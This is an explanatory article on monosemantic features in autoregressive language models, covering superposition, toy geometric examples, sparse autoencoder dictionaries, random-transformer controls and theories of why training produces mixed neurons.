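# The theory of monosemantic features in autoregressive language models

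## What a monosemantic feature is, and where in a language model one could be found

A monosemantic feature is a unit inside a neural network that represents one thing, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Monosemantic units matter to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal computations, because researchers can study them separately and then ask how they combine. A polysemantic unit's activity on a given text reveals little about which of its several meanings is present.

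Language models seem to represent far more properties of text than they have internal dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) estimates that the 2020 model GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, can probably recognise more than 5 million people, and it has learned about many other things too. It is therefore an open question whether such a model contains any monosemantic units, and whether anyone could find them.

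### From text to a prediction

An autoregressive language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, it picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text. Nobody specifies which properties of the text the model should represent internally.

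Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer holds a vector called the residual stream, which begins as a representation of the token. In each layer, two kinds of block add to this vector. Attention blocks carry information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. The stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The numbers the model computes for a particular text are its activations, whereas its weights stay the same from text to text.

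An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's inner layer. In the classic design, it takes the inner product of the residual stream with its input weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP multiplies the result, called the neuron's activation, by the neuron's output weight vector and adds the product to the residual stream.

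After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which is the inner product of the final residual stream with that token's weight vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Ignoring a rescaling step, adding a vector to the final stream raises the scores of tokens whose weight vectors have a positive inner product with the added vector. This is one reason researchers think of a model's contents in terms of directions.

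### What counts as a feature

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" to illustrate what a representation of a text should contain. The headline is about tennis, names two players, reports a decisive victory and describes an event in England. Each of these properties is a plausible feature, but defining a feature in general has proved much harder than listing examples.

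*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input. This seemed too broad to Elhage and colleagues, because it treats "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures, the same as cat and car, which look like features. The second counts only properties that humans understand. This could exclude properties that a network uses, since AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure for which nobody yet has a concept. The third, which they preferred, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular and did not insist on it. It would also cover very little if networks kept mixing properties in their neurons however large they were.

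*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) returns to the broad option and defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, depending only on the text. "This text is a question" is therefore a feature whether or not any model represents it. This breadth is not a problem for the paper's purpose, which is to count how many such functions a layer can hold, whatever they are. It also makes "does this model represent this feature?" a well-posed question, because "feature" and "represent" are defined separately. However, the definition gives no reason to prefer "cat" to "cat plus car". Choosing a preferred list of features requires further assumptions, for example about how few features one text needs.

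Many writers, however, use "feature" for something inside the model. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions and components of circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace the confusion to philosophers' distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal thing that carries it, and its content, which is what it represents. Here, "feature" means the content, a property of the input that a model represents. Neurons, directions and dictionary elements are vehicles, or units. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to, or stands for, only one feature, and "monosemantic feature" is shorthand for a feature together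 with such a unit.

### Neurons, directions and dictionary elements

Asking whether a single neuron is monosemantic makes sense only where the coordinate axes of a space are special in some way. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate every vector that the blocks write to the stream and apply the matching rotation to all the weights that read from it, the model's predictions stay the same, but each coordinate now holds a different mixture of the old ones. Whether "coordinate 512" means one thing therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Inside an MLP, the axes are not arbitrary, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation before it would change what the network computes.

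A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. The effect seems real, since *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that individual neurons predict features better than random linear combinations of neurons do. Researchers disagree about how far the alignment goes. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought clean neurons were rare in large language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and found that most have a single role, or one role whose causal effect far outweighs that of the others, while some are truly polysemantic. They also warn that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what one counts as a single concept. Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing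 that researchers can study networks neuron by neuron without first untangling them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers that essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Part of the disagreement comes from whether one judges a neuron by its inputs or by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to the output on two prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have no topic in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", so it is polysemantic only when judged by its inputs.

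A direction is a more permissive unit because it can be any vector in activation space. It is monosemantic if the model writes only one feature along it, or if the activation's inner product with it tracks only one feature. A model can have monosemantic directions without any monosemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features that lie along the axes of two neurons are rotated together by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

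An element of a learned dictionary is a direction that a separate program has fitted to the model's activations, not a part of the model itself. An element might be active only on French text even though the model makes no use of that direction, and the program might miss a direction that the model does have for French. A list of elements that are each active on one kind of text is therefore only indirect evidence about the model. Researchers can get better evidence by intervening, which means changing the activity along a direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

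### Three features in two dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how active its feature is. For n features with values z₁, …, zₙ and directions a₁, …, aₙ in a space of d dimensions, the activation vector is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ.

The features can be complicated functions of the text; only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all concepts have directions in activation space, from a weak version, in which some do. The weak version is hard to test because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features the hypothesis covers.

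Superposition means that n is larger than d, so that the directions have to overlap. The smallest instructive case, which Shi and colleagues also work through, has three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The inner product of any two of these vectors is −½. We can read feature 1 from h by taking the inner product of h with a₁, which gives z₁ − ½z₂ − ½z₃. The first term is the signal, and the other two are interference, which arises when other features are active and their directions aren't orthogonal to a₁. The same happens for features 2 and 3.

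| Feature values (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Vector h | Readings along a₁, a₂, a₃ | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the reading is exact. When two features are equally active, the readings after the ReLU show the right pair, but at half strength. If one of the two is much weaker, its reading is zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is the same as for a text with no features, so no method of reading h can distinguish the two cases.

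This arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. Suppose each of the three features is active with probability p, independently of the others. Two or more are active together on half of all inputs if p is ½, but on only about 3 inputs in 10,000 if p is 0.01, so the plane can then hold all three with almost no interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks learn arrangements of this sort when their input features are sparse enough.

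A feature is linearly accessible if a single inner product gives its value to within a small error. Elhage and colleagues presented linear accessibility as a benefit of linear representation, because it lets a neuron in the next layer pick out the feature in one step. Garg and colleagues show that a feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. The three features in the plane are an example. They are all linearly represented, but even if only one is ever active, at strength 1, any three reading vectors will give at least one inner product that is off by ⅓ or more. This is because the correct readings would form a 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3, while readings from a plane form a matrix of rank 2 at most. A nonlinear method can recover the features exactly, as long as no more than two are active and none has a negative value. Each point of the plane then has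 only one possible composition, and a search for the combination with the fewest features finds it, including the weak feature that the ReLU lost.

A linear probe can read a feature exactly even when the feature's direction overlaps with others. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector along which a model writes a feature from the probe vector that reads it. Interference depends on the inner product of one feature's probe with another feature's writing direction. For example, if a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (½, √3/2), the two directions are 60 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1/√3) has an inner product of 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction, so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy". Such probes exist whenever the writing directions are linearly independent, which is impossible once n exceeds d.

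### Sparse autoencoders

In the example the directions are known in advance. In a real model only the activation vectors are, and the usual tool for estimating the directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few elements of a dictionary. The dictionary has M elements, and M is usually several times d. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, an encoder computes one coefficient for each element,

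c = ReLU(Eh + r),

where E is a matrix with M rows and r is a vector of constants. A decoder then adds up the elements, which are the columns of a matrix D, each scaled by its coefficient: ĥ = Dc. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

‖h − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly the training favours sparsity. The number of nonzero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient-based training can't reduce it, because small changes in a coefficient almost never change that number and its gradient is therefore almost always zero. The columns of D are usually constrained to have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all its coefficients and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the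 coefficients any sparser.

Each row of E acts as a probe and each column of D as a writing direction. The constants in r can suppress small amounts of interference before the ReLU. The loss has no term for meaning, the next token or what the model does with its activations. A sparse autoencoder therefore finds monosemantic units only if the model's features are sparse and linearly represented, and if the lowest-loss sparse description of the activations happens to use those features.

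### Three views

In one view, from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a language model holds a definite set of monosemantic features as overlapping directions and is in effect "noisily simulating" a larger, sparser network. A second view attributes mixed neurons to the training process itself. Barez and colleagues note in their review of the evidence that training can produce them even in a layer with enough neurons to give every feature its own. A third view is that there is no single correct list of features to find. Williams and colleagues defend this view on philosophical grounds, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) supports it by noting that sparse autoencoders yield no unique decomposition.

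## The view that language models store monosemantic features as overlapping directions

Elhage and colleagues explain mixed neurons by comparing a trained network with an imaginary, much larger one. The imaginary network has a neuron for every feature, and almost all of these neurons are inactive on any one text. The trained network represents the same features with far fewer neurons, so each feature gets a direction that spans many of them. Every neuron then contributes to many features and looks mixed, although the features are as distinct as in the larger network. The drawback is that features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. On this view, language models do contain monosemantic units, but these are usually directions rather than single neurons.

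The idea depends on the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d, although at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular. Three evenly spread directions in a plane have inner products of −½, whereas two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√512, or 0.04, in either direction from zero. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, their effects on the reading of one feature partly cancel and typically add up to about √(20/512), or 0.2. A neuron with a suitable negative bias can ignore an error of that size and still respond to its own feature. With 500 other features active, the typical error would be about as large as the signal, so the idea works only if features are sparse.

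Elhage and colleagues think that features in layers with a privileged basis tend to line up with individual neurons, but that there are too few neurons for every feature to have its own. This would explain why some neurons respond to a single feature while others respond to several.

### Why directions

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, so Elhage and colleagues consider directions the natural way for it to represent features. The better a neuron's input matches its weights, the larger its output, which is added to the next vector along a fixed direction. Directions may also help a model to generalise. If French text adds the same vector whatever the topic, weights trained to use that vector on French recipes will also work on French contracts.

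Evidence that models represent features as directions appeared well before the work on superposition. In word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". Later evidence came from Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first concluded that it represented the board nonlinearly, because they had looked for features such as "black has a piece here". Others then found linear features for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

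That episode suggests that an apparent exception may come from choosing the wrong features, but it doesn't show that all exceptions do. Barez and colleagues list several kinds of counterexample, including features spread over interacting subspaces, and treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Shi and colleagues note that superposition doesn't require every feature to be linear. A layer could hold thousands of linear features in superposition and represent other things differently.

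### Dictionaries for small models

If a model stores features as sparse, overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder might recover them from its activations. Two groups tested this on language models in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, where d is 512 and 1,024 respectively.

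Cunningham and colleagues scored dictionary elements automatically. A language model read texts on which an element was active and wrote a description, then used the description to predict the element's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores varied widely. Among the first five elements in one layer, an element for the number 5 scored 0.57 and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the elements scored higher than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the output of two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank in later layers. Independent component analysis did about as well in layer 4, and the improvement was minimal in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features late in a model may be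 easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the scoring method did not measure.

They also tested whether the elements affected the model's predictions. The model read a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, and then a version with Vanessa in Bob's place. The researchers copied the values of a few elements from the second run into the first and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. They needed fewer dictionary elements than principal components to get equally close. A dictionary learned without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the result depended on sparsity.

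Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied an even simpler model in more detail. It was a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

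Bricken and colleagues had a theoretical reason for choosing a sparse autoencoder. Finding the sparsest combination of elements for a given vector is computationally hard in general, and a transformer layer can't carry out such a search. A powerful recovery method might therefore find features that the model itself couldn't read. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so they expected it to read features about as well as the model does.

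One dictionary element responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated it. This share rose to 98% at high activity and fell to 25% at the lowest. No neuron matched the element; the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues chose this example because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically, so the example doesn't represent the dictionary as a whole.

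To judge typical elements, one of the paper's authors rated 162 elements and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activity separately, because a unit can look monosemantic when it is most active and mixed when it is less active. The median score was 12 for elements and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The difference is large but rests on one person's judgement. Elements also did better in an automated test of the units' effects, in which a language model was given a description of a unit's activity and predicted whether the unit made a given token more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for elements and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

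The researchers also tested the elements' causal effects. When they subtracted the Arabic element's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they fixed elements at high values, the model generated text that matched the elements' descriptions. Replacing the whole MLP activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss, or 94.5% with a dictionary of 131,072 elements.

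Bricken and colleagues did not regard the elements as fully monosemantic, since some mixing might remain at low activity. They also took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. Their choice of a one-layer transformer favoured the linear view, because almost nothing comes between the MLP and the output scores in such a model, so each element's effect on the scores is nearly linear by design.

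### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many elements in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

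| Elements in the dictionary (M) | Share dead | Elements still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

Many of the live elements were much more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. An element for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme code but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers set this code element to a high value on correct code, Claude produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault. Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge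 when they set the bridge element to ten times its normal maximum.

Most of the elements did not simply duplicate neurons. For 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had activity that correlated with the element's above 0.3. Templeton and colleagues also tested elements at their ordinary values. Claude continued the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" with "sad" rather than "happy", and the two elements whose removal most affected this preference represented wanting to be alone and sadness.

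Templeton and colleagues found that their largest dictionary had elements for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Whether a concept had its own element depended on how often it appeared in text. They estimated that finding a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live elements. They thought their dictionaries might be orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take more computation than training Claude had. A model might also spread one feature over several layers, in which case a dictionary for a single layer would capture only part of it.

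The researchers had no independent standard of correctness, and nobody knew how well a low autoencoder loss indicated that they had got what they wanted. They described superposition as a useful theory that had received little testing.

Researchers have since trained dictionaries on GPT-4 and many open models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts disappointing results in some practical uses and reports that most of the designs it tested missed nearly all the features planted in synthetic data. Barez and colleagues (2026) still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

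### Interpretable elements without superposition

Part of the reason is that dictionary learning can return interpretable elements when there is no superposition. A small example shows how. Suppose a plane holds two features, "in French" along (1, 0) and "is a question" along (0, 1), each with value 0 or 1. The directions are perpendicular and n equals d, so nothing overlaps. Now fit a sparse autoencoder with three elements. A French question has the vector (1, 1). Building it from the two feature directions takes two coefficients of 1 and incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A third element along (1/√2, 1/√2) can build the same vector with one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. An encoder that uses it correctly is easy to write down:

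c₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), c₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), c₃ = ReLU(√2(h₁ + h₂ − 1)).

Three elements then give a perfect reconstruction. One responds to French text that isn't a question, one to questions that aren't in French, and one to French questions. All three are easy to interpret, and they outnumber the plane's two dimensions. If we also rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the example has mixed coordinates and a larger dictionary of clean elements, as in the experiments, but it still has no superposition.

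The size of a dictionary is therefore poor evidence about n, because the researcher chooses M. Something similar to the French questions may happen in Claude, where one "San Francisco" element in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two elements in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear whether linear representation and superposition describe real networks accurately. It argues that settling this requires tools that separate what an autoencoder imposes from what the network contains.

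### Dictionaries for random transformers

One way to separate the structure a model learns from the structure already in its text is to train autoencoders on a transformer with randomised weights. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. Many of the resulting elements responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers found these hard to interpret. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone supplies.

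Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies from the start of training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of these copies kept the trained word embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained models a new random vector at every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

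Each autoencoder had 64 elements per dimension, allowed 32 to be active at once, and was trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers sampled 100 elements from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. They then gave the language model texts with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether the marked tokens activated the element. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the random-vector control were close to guessing. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits the earlier finding with one layer.

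A random network can produce interpretable elements, and Heap and colleagues suggest that this may be because the structure is already in the input. If a vector h is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives another sparse sum with the same coefficients and new directions. A random layer can therefore pass on the sparse structure of text without having learned anything. They also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

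Word identity alone gives a network plenty of structure. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so even random embeddings give the tokens overlapping directions. An element that responds only to "trainers" may accurately describe a network with random embeddings. The experiment shows that a good interpretability score is no evidence that the model learned the feature in training, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder's elements correspond to nothing in the network.

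Defenders of the 2023 and 2024 results can reply that other measurements show a difference between trained and random models that the scores miss. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each element's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, while elements in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had elements that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues say they don't deny that autoencoders capture more from trained models than from random ones.

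Bricken and colleagues had already offered another reply, based on causal effects. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. If removing the Arabic element harms the prediction of Arabic text, the later weights must be using that direction, and the statistics of the text can't explain this on their own. This is the best evidence that at least some elements correspond to something in the model. Removing an element at its ordinary value is a more convincing test than raising it to ten times its maximum, because such extreme values never occur in normal use.

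Korznikov and colleagues show that success on a standard editing test is weaker evidence than it looks. They used the trained models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In some autoencoders, the encoder or the dictionary stayed at its random starting values. In others, each dictionary element had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

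However, these elements could have learned a great deal within the 0.8 limit. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so an element that combines 0.8 of the random direction with 0.6 of the feature's direction satisfies the limit. Its cosine similarity with the feature is about 0.6, which is far above chance. The autoencoders with fully frozen parts are therefore a cleaner control.

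Even a perfect causal test would show only that the model uses a certain direction. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would also have to show that a layer holds more than d separate features and that their directions overlap for this reason. Mixed neurons don't prove superposition, because they can occur without it. Bricken and colleagues eliminated superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still mixed.

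They traced this to the loss that language models minimise, the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct next token. Suppose a text has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which determines a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly for A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron has the lower loss, even though a single active neuron leaves no room for overlapping features. Mixed neurons in a real model could come from this effect, from superposition or from accidents of training, and according to Shi and colleagues nobody has measured how much each contributes.

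## The view that training itself produces mixed neurons

Mixed neurons may result from training as much as from the number of features in text. Training lowers a network's loss, so the best solution gives a feature its own dimension only if no other use of that dimension would lower the loss more. Training also starts from random weights, and an unlucky start can leave two unrelated features on one neuron while other neurons stay free. On this view, some monosemantic neurons are missing because they would make the network worse, and others because training happened not to find them. Researchers can hope to recover only the second group without hurting the network's performance.

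### How the best solution divides up dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i, which the network writes along the vector aᵢ, as

Cᵢ = (aᵢ·aᵢ)² / Σⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all n features, including i itself. If aᵢ is perpendicular to every other feature's vector, only the term for i remains in the sum and the capacity is 1. Every overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. A feature that the network ignores has a vector of zero and, by convention, a capacity of 0. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane each have a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have ½ each.

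In both examples the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, 2 for the plane and 1 for the line. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total cannot exceed d. The inner products of aᵢ with all n feature vectors form a vector in a space with one axis per feature, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and axis i. The vector is a linear function of aᵢ, which has d coordinates, so all n vectors formed this way lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. Within that subspace, the squared cosine with axis i is largest for the projection of the axis's unit vector, where it equals the projection's squared length. Cᵢ is therefore at most that squared length. The squared lengths of all n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities add up to at most d.

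The rule for dividing up this total comes from economics. At the optimum, all features with capacities between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for each. Otherwise, the network could lower the loss by shifting capacity from one feature to another. A feature with a whole dimension may have a higher marginal benefit because it can't use more capacity, and a feature with none may have a lower one because it has none to give up. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that each permitted allocation can be realised by some set of vectors.

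Scherlis and colleagues worked out the allocation exactly for a small network. Each feature xᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the feature's importance. Each of its d neurons takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the total plus a constant. The answer also depends on the kurtosis κ, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is active with probability p and then takes one of two opposite values, κ is 1/p. When κ is above 3, the best capacities are

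Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/t − 2] / (κ − 3),

with anything below 0 replaced by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. The threshold t takes whatever value makes the capacities sum to d.

In an example with two neurons and four features, the features have importances 20, 7, 5 and 1, and each is active on one input in 11, so κ is 11. The right threshold is t = 10, and the formula reduces to (vᵢ − 2)/8.

| Feature | Importance | Capacity | Marginal benefit of capacity |
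|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 800 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.625 | 200 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.375 | 200 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 50 |

One neuron can then respond to feature 1 alone while the other computes (2.5x₂ + 1.94x₃)², or about 6.25x₂² + 3.75x₃² + 9.7x₂x₃. The last term is interference, since the target contains no such product, but it is nonzero on only one input in 121. The average squared error is 125, compared with 260 if the mixed neuron served only feature 2. Sharing no longer helps once features are common enough. When κ is 3 or less, which here means p is at least ⅓, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the others.

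A feature can have a whole dimension to itself without having its own neuron. Capacities don't change when all the feature vectors rotate together, and in this network the output doesn't change either. If u and w are the inputs to the two neurons, then u² + w² equals ((u + w)/√2)² + ((u − w)/√2)², so a network in which both neurons mix features 1, 2 and 3 has the same loss. This network has no privileged basis, though a ReLU would give it one. When Scherlis and colleagues trained ReLU versions with six features and three neurons, they found the same broad pattern, in which some features are dropped, some share dimensions and some get a whole dimension.

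The theory also assumes that features are independent. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, point out that some features share dimensions because they are related. A model may place the days of the week in one subspace to represent their cyclic order, and giving each day its own perpendicular direction would lose that order.

### Collisions by chance

A network can end up with mixed neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, by Lecomte and colleagues, attributes this to the network's random initial weights. By chance, one neuron may start as the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and training can then strengthen both connections.

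Their network has n features and at least as many neurons, so d ≥ n. It writes feature i along a vector aᵢ, reads it back with the same vector and applies a ReLU. The training data contain one feature at a time, always with the value 1, and the loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ)² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁].

The first term favours vectors of length 1, the second penalises positive overlaps, and the third favours vectors that use few neurons.

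The third term eventually leaves one neuron with the whole feature. Ignoring overlaps and constant factors, training pushes a weight of size s up at a rate of (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)s and down at the fixed rate λ. If ‖aᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.3 has an upward push of 0.03 and grows, while a weight of 0.05 has an upward push of only 0.005 and shrinks. As the vector's length approaches 1, the size a weight needs to avoid shrinking rises until only one weight remains, usually the one that was largest at the start.

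Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/d. If their weights there have the same sign, their inner product is positive, and the penalty drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the weights are +1 and −1, the inner product is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The loss is then as low as it would be with separate neurons, so training does not separate them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs, so about n²/(4d) neurons should end up mixed. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons when d is 256 and 4 when d is 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the formula fitted fairly well.

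Adding neurons is a poor way to prevent this kind of mixing. Superposition becomes unnecessary once the number of neurons, d, reaches the number of features, n, but the expected number of neurons mixed by chance falls below one only when d exceeds n²/4. That threshold is about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and 250 billion for a million features.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. If two features with weights +1 and −1 are active together, they cancel and the network loses both, but the training data never include such cases. One reader of the report predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were often active together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the result depends on excluding such cases, but thought this fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also acknowledged that training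 seldom includes a penalty like their third term, but Shi and colleagues report that noise can also preserve the accidental overlaps. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper by Lecomte and colleagues, repeats their general argument. None of this work establishes what share of the mixed neurons in a language model arose by chance.

### Equally good solutions with clean and mixed neurons

If training arrives by chance at one of several solutions with equal loss, changing the training procedure could make neurons more monosemantic without raising the loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that it can, at least in a small network. They generated inputs with 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, and compressed them into 64 dimensions with a fixed random projection. The network then used a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to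 recover the original values. The researchers counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

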